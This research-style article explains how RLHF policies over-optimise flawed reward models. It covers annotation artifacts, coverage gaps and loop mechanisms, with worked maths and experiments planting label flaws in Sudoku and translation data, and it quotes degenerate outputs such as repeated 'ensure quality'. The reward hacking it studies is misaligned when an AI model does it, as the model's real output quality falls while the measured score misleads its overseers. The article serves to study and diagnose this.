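# Repetitive and Incoherent Text from Over-Optimised Reward Models, and the Role of Annotation Artifacts

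## How reward models are trained and how text is optimised against them

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a single score. Developers train it on human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, so that the answers people prefer get higher scores. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write text that scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Because the score only approximates human judgement, heavy training can lead the policy to produce text that scores well but that people would rate poorly, some of it repetitive or meaningless.

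Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a policy for thousands of steps against a small proxy reward model and asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer names no company. It opens with a muddled sentence about donations and sponsorships, moves on to what companies "should ensure", and ends up repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance and ensure quality" until it breaks off. The proxy gave this answer 7.1, while a much larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges, gave it −0.9. Over the whole run, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

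### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 of these pairs for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by showing labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asking which was better. They built the reward model from a language model that could already summarise, adding a final layer that outputs one number.

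The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the probability that a labeller picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind, so confident mistakes affect training most.

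The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged, and developers can choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of human-written summaries, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets it at the average score of the policy's answers before optimisation. The 7.1 and the −0.9 above may therefore be on different scales, and the direction each score moved during training is more informative than the gap between them.

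The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with each other 60–75% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, and those labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Random disagreement mostly makes a reward model's scores less precise. Systematic bias in the labels is worse, because more data of the same kind will only reinforce it.

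### Two ways to push the score up

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the writing as a chain of decisions. At each step the model has the prompt and everything written so far, and it picks the next token from a vocabulary that in the LLaMA models runs to 32,000 entries. Training then goes round a loop:

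1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer.
3. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less so.
4. The changed policy writes the next batch.

The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so a single number serves as feedback on every token. Most developers also subtract from this score a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting version.

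In best-of-n, the developer draws n answers to the same prompt from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. This makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so a loop with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model stays very rare even at n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

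### Measuring how far the output has moved

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and the reference model:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

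Suppose the whole output is one token, either "good" or "quality", and the reference model produces each half the time. After training, the policy produces "quality" 90% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence would be zero if the policy had not changed, and would reach its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the policy produced only "quality".

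For best-of-n there is a formula that needs only n:

$$D_{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Eight samples give at most 1.2 nats, 512 give at most 5.2, and 12,500 give at most about 8.4. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 because of limited computing power. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of GPU time. Because the bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, one more nat would have taken about 2.7 times as long.

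Many papers, including those by Stiennon and Gao and their colleagues, treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound, using a counterexample much like the two-token world above. If "quality" scores higher, best-of-4 returns "good" only when all four draws are "good", which happens one time in sixteen. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 12,500, the true divergence is still 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 8.4.

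The error shrinks when each answer is improbable, because the n draws then rarely contain duplicates. Long answers usually meet this condition. For example, an answer of fifty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. For one-word answers, the published figures can be far too high.

Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. Most PPO runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below a KL divergence of 150 nats, and an overoptimised summariser by Stiennon and colleagues reached about 250, roughly thirty times the figure for best-of-12,500. KL is not a reliable measure of how hard a policy has exploited the reward model, because a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the score, which increases KL without raising the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to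 compare different methods of optimisation.

### Overoptimisation and overfitting

Overoptimisation is continuing to train after true quality starts to fall, while the reward model's score still rises. Gao and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training policies against one reward model to different degrees and having labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

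Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. An overfitted model improves on its training examples but gets worse on held-out ones, so a held-out test with a sound measure exposes the problem. In overoptimisation, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*, the score rises on held-out prompts too, because the policy really has become better at what the reward model measures. Testing on more prompts will not reveal the problem if the same reward model is used to score the outputs.

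The reward model can itself overfit while it learns from the labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes this reward overfitting, in which the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons worsens after one pass through the data, from reward overoptimisation, which appears later, as the policy trains. Overfitting can contribute to overoptimisation. Lambert describes overoptimisation as a measurement problem and not a generalisation problem. This is right about the policy, but the measurement may well be bad because the reward model generalised badly.

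### Annotation artifacts and coverage gaps

An inflated reward is a higher score than careful human judges would give the same text. It can result from what the labelled data contains or from what it lacks.

An annotation artifact is a surface pattern that correlates with good labels because of how people selected or labelled the data, not because it makes text better. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) popularised the term in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To create the dataset they studied, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. A simple classifier without access to the original sentence picked the right category 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common category. Words like "nobody", for example, were a sign of contradiction. This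 can happen even if no individual example is wrong, because the skew is in the sample as a whole.

A coverage gap is a kind of text so rare in the labelled data that the labels don't constrain the reward model's score for it. The model still gives such text a score, which can be wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute these errors to a flexible model having to extrapolate from little feedback.

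*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of an annotation artifact and a coverage gap in machine translation. The artifact occurred in a set of expert-marked translations where the word "conduct" was rare, but the experts had marked about 95% of its occurrences as free of error. A reward model trained on those marks overvalued the word, and the policy began to insert it where it made no sense. The coverage gap occurred in another set, of 247,157 rated translations, where only 58 were highly repetitive, with repeats making up more than 40% of their three-token sequences. The reward model trained on that set had almost no examples from which to learn a penalty for repetition and applied none, scoring long repetitive translations at 42.7 on average and less repetitive ones at 42.3.

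Counting words in the labelled data can, in principle, expose an artifact. Finding a gap in the data requires scoring texts of a kind the data lack. A single bad output may involve both. In the case from Yang and colleagues, "quality" and "integrity" are approving words that may have gone with favourable labels, which would be an artifact. The preference pairs also came from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. If that policy seldom looped, the reward model did not learn from the pairs that the fortieth "quality" is worse than the first, which would be a gap. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

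### Kinds of degenerate text

Degenerate text is output that loops, repeats a word or phrase out of place, or stops making sense. It helps to sort the cases by what a reader would notice:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Loop | "Javascript, Javascript, Javascript", and so on without end (Lambert) |
| Misplaced favourite word | Countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus (Pang and colleagues) |
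| Incoherent string | "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise?" (Stiennon and colleagues) |
| Stock format | Answer after answer opening with "Certainly!" (Lambert) |

These categories overlap. The incoherent string comes from a summary of a post about a broken fridge, and nearly the same garbled phrases, including the misspellings, appear in the same policy's summaries of posts about gymnastics and a roommate's rent. The summaries are close to gibberish, although Stiennon and colleagues note that they still convey the rough gist of each post. They also follow a stock format, which is otherwise the mildest kind of failure because each answer may read well and the repetition shows only across many of them.

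The form of a text can suggest its cause but can't establish it. A misplaced favourite word suggests an artifact, because something must have singled that word out. Loops are consistent with a coverage gap, but they may also come from ordinary language-model training, which Pang and colleagues note can give repetitive text a high probability before any reward model is involved. Attributing a loop to the reward model therefore requires evidence from the labels, the scores, or how the output changed during training.

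## Theory of how a labelling artifact becomes repeated text

An artifact in the labels leads to repetitive output only if three conditions hold. The reward model has to give the pattern a high score, the score has to stay high as the pattern recurs, and the policy has to generate repeated text during training. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how high the score can go. It is harder to predict whether the score will still be high at the tenth occurrence, because the labels seldom cover that case. The third condition is easily met, since language models fall into loops even without a reward model.

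### Where the term "annotation artifact" comes from

Gururangan and colleagues used the term "annotation artifacts" for the traces of shortcuts that crowd workers take when writing many sentences quickly. To write a sentence that followed from a photo caption, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To contradict a caption, they often wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example of a sentence that follows from a caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with that category.

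Other researchers used different names. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics", but itself uses "hypothesis-only bias", where the hypothesis is the sentence the worker writes. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) suggests that the patterns can come from selection bias in how researchers prepare a dataset. This broader explanation fits reward models better, because people who label preference pairs usually judge text they did not write. An artifact in their labels must come from which answers they saw or how they chose between them.

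Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often pick the right category for machine-written examples too, without seeing the original sentence. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on another model's examples than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models leave some of the same patterns in their examples.

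Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, put the idea into mathematical form. Suppose a word has no connection with the label, so that half the examples containing it are positive and half are negative. Whenever the person collecting the data meets the word in a negative example, they discard that example with probability r and draw another. The share of positive examples among those containing the word is then

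$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With r = 0 the share is one half, as it should be. With r = 0.5 it is two thirds, and it approaches 1 as r does. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on the wrong value. Gardner and colleagues consider this procedure a reasonable approximation of the result of many kinds of bias, though they do not think people literally collect data this way.

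They also define artifacts strictly. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, yet they call the correlation spurious because the word can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark. This may seem excessive for a program that only sorts existing reviews, where relying on "amazing" would help, but it makes more sense for a reward model, because the policy chooses which words to write. A word that normally accompanies good answers stops being a sign of quality once the policy can put it anywhere.

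### From label to score

The size of the bonus that a reward model gives to a single token is easiest to see in an idealised case. As an illustration, suppose the model adds a weight w to an answer's score if the token appears in it, and labellers compare pairs of answers that are identical except for that token. Everything else in the two scores cancels, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{answer with the token wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

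If the answer with the token wins 95% of these pairs, the best-fitting weight is the one that makes the formula equal 0.95:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

This bonus multiplies the odds of winning by 19. An answer that would otherwise lose nine times out of ten has odds of 1 to 9. Adding the token raises the reward model's predicted odds to 19 to 9, or a 68% chance of winning, so one word outweighs a difference in quality that most labellers could see.

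The same calculation links the bonus to biased data collection. If the process that Gardner and colleagues describe operates on preference pairs and discards a fraction r of the contrary examples, the odds in the token's favour are 1/(1 − r) and the fitted weight is −ln(1 − r). Discarding half of the contrary examples gives a weight of 0.69, while a weight of 2.94 requires discarding about 95% of them.

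The two answers in a real preference pair differ in many ways, so a reward model divides the credit among those differences. If good answers tend to be thorough and to contain "ensure", the weight on "ensure" depends on how well the model has learned to recognise thoroughness. The figure of 2.94 therefore applies to a token that gets all the credit.

A perfect record is worse than a 95% record because it makes the maximum-likelihood weight w infinite. If the answer with the token wins all 20 pairs, the probability of the observed labels is the formula above raised to the twentieth power, which always increases with w.

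*Iterative Data Smoothing* gives a similar example with three answers, one of which is truly better than the other two by one point. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the best answer with one rival and only one comparison with the other. The second rival has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the fitted model places it infinitely far above the best answer, and a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward will always choose it. The paper attributes this to the standard training loss, which handles data badly when some comparisons are common and others are very rare.

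In practice, developers keep the weight from growing without limit by adding a regularisation term, which penalises large weights, or by stopping training early. In the example with 20 wins out of 20, a penalty of λw²/2 gives a weight of 2.1 when λ is 1, 3.9 when λ is 0.1 and 5.8 when λ is 0.01. Without a penalty, the weight grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training for ten times as long adds about 2.3. The labels are the same in every case, so the training settings determine how large the bonus becomes.

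Rare tokens can also get a perfect record by luck. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, none of which affects quality, and each token decides five pairs. Each has a one in 32 chance of winning all five, so about 1,000 tokens would do so. A real reward model does not fit each token separately, and what it has learned about related words should restrain many of these weights, but a single token with an inflated score is enough for a policy to exploit.

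Gardner and colleagues propose a statistical test for finding such words. It compares how often a word appears with a given label to the rate expected by chance, using a threshold strict enough to account for testing 28,000 words. On a well-known inference dataset, it flagged many more words than earlier methods had, including common ones such as "for", "to" and "near" that were only slightly associated with a label. These words still affected a model trained on the data. When given a single word as its only input, the model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, for words with strong statistical evidence of bias than for words with weak evidence.

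The test works less well for rare words. With the same threshold and an expected win rate of one half, the test would not flag a token that wins 20 out of 20 pairs, because a run that long could too easily happen by chance when 28,000 words are checked. The token would need 22 straight wins to be flagged, but an unregularised reward model would give it an unlimited bonus after its first win.

### Why accuracy does not reveal a rare artifact

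Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with labels held back from training. This test barely detects errors on rare patterns. If a pattern appears in 0.05% of the examples, or five pairs in a test set of 10,000, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

Random variation hides a change this small. For a reward model that is right 75% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy on 10,000 pairs is about 0.43 percentage points, more than eight times the largest possible effect. The test would need about three million pairs for the effect to equal two standard errors. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs would reduce the noise, but the developer would need a second model known to be free of the artifact.

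The test labels may also contain the artifact, because developers often split one collection of labels at random into a training set and a held-out test set, which then share the same bias. A reward model that learns the artifact agrees with more of the test labels and so scores higher. In a Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues planted false labels in 0.05% of the examples. The resulting reward model was 99.3% accurate on held-out data but wrong about every invalid grid they tried that had the planted pattern.

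A reward model's accuracy is averaged over the labelled data, but reinforcement learning changes how often each kind of text appears. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to a pattern found in one answer out of 2,000, the error barely affects its average accuracy. Training can then spread the pattern to most of the policy's answers, where the error matters a great deal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as optimisation pushing the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

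A test set built around a known artifact can better reveal whether models rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models on the examples that their simple classifier got wrong without seeing the original sentence. The models scored 69–73% on these examples, compared with 85–87% on the full test set. The method worked because the artifacts were common enough to help with two thirds of the examples. To find a pattern in 0.05% of the data this way, researchers would need to know what to look for.

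### From score to repetition

A large bonus for one occurrence of a token does not by itself make repetition worthwhile. If the labelled answers contain the token once or not at all, the labels determine only the difference in score between those two cases. The score for ten occurrences depends on how the reward model happens to extrapolate.

Three simple rules illustrate how much this matters. Under all three, the first occurrence adds a bonus of 2.94 points, and every occurrence subtracts 0.5 points because it takes the place of a useful word. The additive rule gives every occurrence the full bonus, the diminishing rule gives each occurrence half the bonus of the one before, and the saturating rule gives a bonus only to the first.

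| Occurrences | Additive | Diminishing | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| 50 | 122.0 | −19.1 | −22.1 |

All three rules fit the labels equally well because they give the same scores for zero and one occurrence, but their highest-scoring answers are very different. Under the additive rule, an answer filled with the token scores highest, since every extra copy adds 2.44 points. Under the diminishing rule, the best answer has three copies, and under the saturating rule it has exactly one.

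An additive reward gives the same bonus for each copy of a token. If that bonus is larger than the reward lost by displacing another word, the optimal answer repeats the token as many times as will fit, and if the bonus is smaller than that loss, the optimal answer omits the token. A saturating reward, which gives little or nothing for further copies, would more likely produce a misplaced favourite word or a stock opening, because every answer gains by including the token once.

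It is uncertain which rule comes closest to a real reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula does not require the score to add up over repeated occurrences of a feature. The clearest additive case is a reward that scores each token separately and sums the results, as in one of the translation experiments by Pang and colleagues. Their reward model gave an ellipsis a score close to the maximum of one. Because the scores are summed, a second ellipsis can add as much to the reward as the first, and the policy came to use ellipses in most of its translations.

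Even there, adding the ellipsis only helps if it scores higher than the alternatives. A correct ordinary word might also score close to one, so replacing it would gain almost nothing. The ellipsis has an advantage where the policy can't reliably predict the right word, because an ellipsis scores well in almost any context. Summing scores over tokens can also favour longer answers, since each extra token with a positive score increases the total.

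How the score changes as copies are added also matters, because reinforcement learning improves the policy gradually. Under the additive rule, each extra copy raises the score, so training can move towards a loop in small steps. If the score fell at the second copy and recovered only at the twentieth, the policy would be unlikely to learn to loop unless it produced a long loop by chance.

### Loops without a reward model

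Language models easily produce long loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, a language model trained only to predict web text. When the model always chose its most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% for human-written text. Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities lowered the model's figure to 0.22%, but much of the resulting text was incoherent.

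Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made another one more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. More than 90% of the tokens became more probable at the first repeat, and the probabilities kept rising with further repeats until they levelled off. Repeating strings of random words had the same effect, which suggests that the model was copying from the context whether or not the text made sense.

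Xu and colleagues found that when a sentence was more probable to begin with, its probability reached a high ceiling after fewer repeats. Reinforcement learning against a reward model makes high-scoring phrases more probable. If the finding carries over to policies trained this way, an inflated score would make a phrase both more common and quicker to loop.

The effect makes training much more likely to find a loop. If a phrase had a 1% chance of appearing at a given point and each appearance were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and training would almost certainly never produce it. If the chance instead rose to 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% over the next four repeats and stayed at 90% for the last five, the chance of ten in a row would be about one in 16,000. A training run that samples hundreds of thousands of answers would produce this loop many times, and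 the reward model would score it each time.

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace it to repetition in the training text in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the model's output, and models looped much less when training partly blocked their attention to repeated words. This explanation is compatible with self-reinforcement, since a model could learn from repetitive training text that repetition tends to continue.

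Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested that possibility on small models that learned to find paths through a graph. A model could move towards the goal or go back to the start. When one training example in 1,000 was a loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it had gone back to the start several times, the probability that it would do so again rose towards 100%. Without loops in the training data, the probability stayed roughly constant.

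Pipis and colleagues also explain how a loop can begin. In one version of their task, the training examples moved forward 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. At one junction, the model could not tell which of five paths was correct, so an ideal learner with that limitation would split the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Going back was then the most probable single action, and under greedy decoding the models often went back and forth between the start and the junction. They suggest that real models loop for similar reasons when the next useful step is hard to learn and restating something is easy. A phrase with an inflated reward could play the same role as going back, because it is a dependable choice when the policy does not know which useful sentence would score well. This is only an analogy, since their result concerns models that learn to imitate examples,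 not models trained on a reward.

Several mechanisms inside these networks appear to contribute to repetition. Some attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, act as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and make the model more likely to produce whatever came next. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), some neurons in the middle layers detect repetition, while others near the output make the model copy, often by amplifying signals from induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which switching off a small set of these "repetition neurons" substantially reduced repetitive output.

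Identical loops can also arise in different ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) collected cases in which a model started looping after ordinary text, then made it produce the same loops by showing it each repeated sequence twice. In the ordinary cases, the model's confidence was high from the start and many attention heads contributed to the repetition. In the prompted cases, its confidence began low and rose quickly, and some heads counteracted the repetition. Two heads were active in both cases, but after ordinary text their activity peaked only once the model had repeated itself. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one mechanism may start a loop and copying then helps sustain it.

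Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied the point at which models that write long chains of reasoning get stuck in a loop. At that point, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. The model attended mostly to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so once the recent text was repetitive, little else could break the loop. The models often began repeating ideas before they repeated wording.

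They also tested models that were never trained on human feedback. On 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, three of these base models looped 16–22% of the time, while five instruction-tuned models looped 18–25% of the time. Gemma-2-27B, the only model tested in both forms, went from 16% to 25% after instruction tuning. All of that increase came from repeated digits in long calculations, which a reward model's preference for certain words would hardly explain.

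Repetition may therefore not require an additive reward, since even a saturating one could make a phrase common enough for the language model to start repeating it. Random sampling, which developers normally use during reinforcement learning, prevents most loops at first, as the results from Holtzman and colleagues show. But training also concentrates probability on high-scoring text, and as the policy becomes more certain of its next token, sampling from it becomes more like greedy decoding. No direct measurement separates the reward model's effect from the language model's own tendency to repeat, but scoring the same text with one copy of the phrase and with ten would at least show whether the reward model favours the repetition.

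### Causal routes and what they predict

Pang and colleagues distinguish three ways that bad text can get a high score. Inspecting the data should reveal something different in each case, and a different repair should work.

**Mislabelled examples.** Annotators may repeatedly make the same mistake. Pang and colleagues imagine annotators who carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective negotiation, which would lead a reward model to score long nonsense highly. If this is the cause, careful judges should disagree with the original labels. Correcting those labels and retraining the reward model should remove the inflated score, but hiring more annotators with the same habits should not.

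Biased selection can teach a reward model that a phrase is good in itself, for example if all the translations that contain "united nations" happen to be good ones. Relabelling would not help, because the labels are right. A word count should show the imbalance, and adding bad translations that contain the phrase should reduce the bonus the model gives it. More data from the same source should leave the bonus in place, as the formula from Gardner and colleagues implies. Removing the suspicious examples can create a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two categories.

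The choice of annotators can have a similar effect. If the people who label the data prefer their own variety of English, the reward model may learn to favour it. Having the same group check the labels would not reveal this preference, but a different group should label the data differently.

**Coverage gaps.** Pang and colleagues mention a negotiation program that drifted into incomprehensible sentences because its reward did not cover them. Correcting the existing labels would not help with such text, because those labels do not determine its score. For the same reason, reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points should sometimes disagree about it, although they could also share the same error. Adding a modest number of labelled examples of repetitive text should help a great deal, because the existing data contains none.

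A gap also makes the reward model score some unfamiliar text too low and some too high. The policy learns to avoid the text that scores too low, so those errors rarely show in the output. During training, it finds the text that scores too high and produces it more often.

The routes can combine: biased selection could give a word its initial bonus, and a coverage gap could then keep the reward model from learning to lower the score when the word appears ten times. In that case, adding bad answers that use the word once to the training data should reduce misplaced uses. Adding labelled loops should reduce the repetition but might leave one copy of the word in every answer.

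## Training experiments that trace bad text back to the labels

Researchers can test whether flawed labels cause bad text by planting a known flaw in the labels, training a reward model on them, training a policy against that reward model and checking whether the flaw appears in the output. Pang and colleagues did this with Sudoku grids, once for each of the three causal routes. They also trained translation and summarisation models on real annotations without planted flaws. Later experiments with larger language models have repeated parts of this procedure, mostly for length and formatting.

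### Planted flaws in Sudoku

In a valid Sudoku grid, every row, every column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Pang and colleagues wrote each grid out row by row as a string of 81 digits, gave the policy the first 36 to 80 of them and had it write the rest. Sudoku suits this kind of test because a program can check whether every answer is correct and the experimenter controls which patterns go with which labels. The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

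The first experiment simulated annotators who make a systematic mistake. The reward model's training data had half a million grids labelled valid and half a million labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the grids) were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The resulting model, described earlier, was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids but accepted every full-length invalid grid ending in 7 that the researchers tried. It rejected all 1,000 grids that ended in 7 but had too few digits, so the false rule it had learned was narrow and left most of its correct knowledge intact.

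Soon after reinforcement learning began, most of the policy's grids ended in 7. The share settled at around 85%, compared with 0.1% of the correct reference answers. The average reward rose above 0.8, which would mean that more than 80% of the grids were valid if the reward model were accurate, but fewer than 15% were. A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The labelling mistakes did little harm there because imitation teaches a policy to end grids in 7 only about as often as its examples do, which is once in a thousand. Reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring pattern more common however rare it is in the data.

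The 0.05% figure is easy to overinterpret, because Pang and colleagues left out the examples that would have contradicted the mistakes. About one in nine ordinary Sudoku grids ends in 7, so a normal sample of 500,000 invalid grids would have included some 55,000 correctly labelled grids ending in 7, enough to outweigh the 500 mistakes. Without them, every grid ending in 7 was labelled valid, and a perfect correlation like this pushes a fitted weight towards infinity. Their experiment therefore shows what a rare mistake can do when nothing else in the data contradicts it. They had in mind sentences on rare topics that annotators consistently misjudge, and contrary examples might well be missing there too.

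In the second experiment every label was correct, but the researchers' selection of grids was flawed. They used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones sampled at random. The last row of a valid grid never repeats a digit, but 99.9% of the invalid grids did repeat one there, because nine random digits have only about a 0.1% chance of all being different. A reward model could therefore classify almost every grid correctly by checking only the last row, and this one was 99.9% accurate on held-out grids.

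The policy wrote about 146,000 grids in the first 1,500 steps of training. The table gives the number of each kind, with the average reward in brackets.

| Last nine digits | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |
| Repeats | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |

Of the grids without repeats, 92.8% were wrong, but they scored almost as well as the valid ones. The policy had only 0.016 points of reward to gain by getting the other rows, columns and boxes right.

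This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the first experiment. A policy that starts by imitating valid grids will already avoid repeats in the last row, so the large number of non-repeating grids may not be due to the reward. The average of 0.670 for grids with repeats is also surprising, because every such grid in the labelled data was invalid. The policy's mistakes were probably much closer to valid grids than random strings are. Training on random bad examples seems to have prepared the reward model poorly for scoring the near misses that a trained policy produces.

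The artifact in this experiment was the absence of repetition. A reward model that favours text without repeats can still give nonsense a high score.

The third experiment left a coverage gap, because all 400,000 labelled grids ended in 1 and the reward model was never trained on other endings. The researchers made the invalid grids by swapping digits in valid ones, which gives harder examples than random sampling. The reward model was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. During reinforcement learning the reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid. Every label was correct, and no pattern in the data favoured the other endings.

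Pang and colleagues do not report a Sudoku run without the flaw, so their success rates mix its effect with whatever reinforcement learning would have done to these small policies anyway. This matters least for the first experiment, since it is hard to think of another reason for one arbitrary digit to go from 0.1% of endings to 85%. They also chose the strength of the KL penalty that gave the highest reward on validation prompts, which favours exploitation. They did this to show that the effect exists, and they say that they did not measure how easily it arises.

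### Expert-marked translations

To test on real annotations, Pang and colleagues used Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors. They trained a reward model to predict whether each token lay in an error-free stretch. The policy was a translation model with 82.6 million parameters, already trained by imitation.

The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses unmarked. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The policy's score on BLEU, an independent measure of overlap with reference translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 in several runs afterwards.

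When the researchers trained the reward model and the policy again, the policy overused different words and phrases. In one run it overused "conduct", the misplaced word described earlier, which makes up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data. In another it overused "in accordance with". The published examples from the "conduct" run all contain the phrase "been able to conduct". One sentence uses it twice, ending with the claim that many people "have been able to conduct attention". This is the closest these translations come to the repetition that an additive reward would encourage. All of these runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, which was not enough to prevent the overuse from spreading.

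The high percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because annotators who mark at most five errors leave most words of a decent translation unmarked. "Conduct" was left unmarked 95% of the time. If the rate for all tokens were 90%, a figure Pang and colleagues do not report, the odds of "conduct" being unmarked would be only about twice the average. The evidence is stronger for the ellipsis because they also tracked its reward during training, and it stayed high as the ellipsis spread.

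Pang and colleagues also did not change the labels for either token and retrain, as they could with Sudoku. In their slides for the paper, they state as fact that the policy exploits the correlation between "conduct" and high reward. This is probably right, but the evidence for it is the label counts and the strange sentences, and a reward model can overvalue a word for reasons other than its label count.

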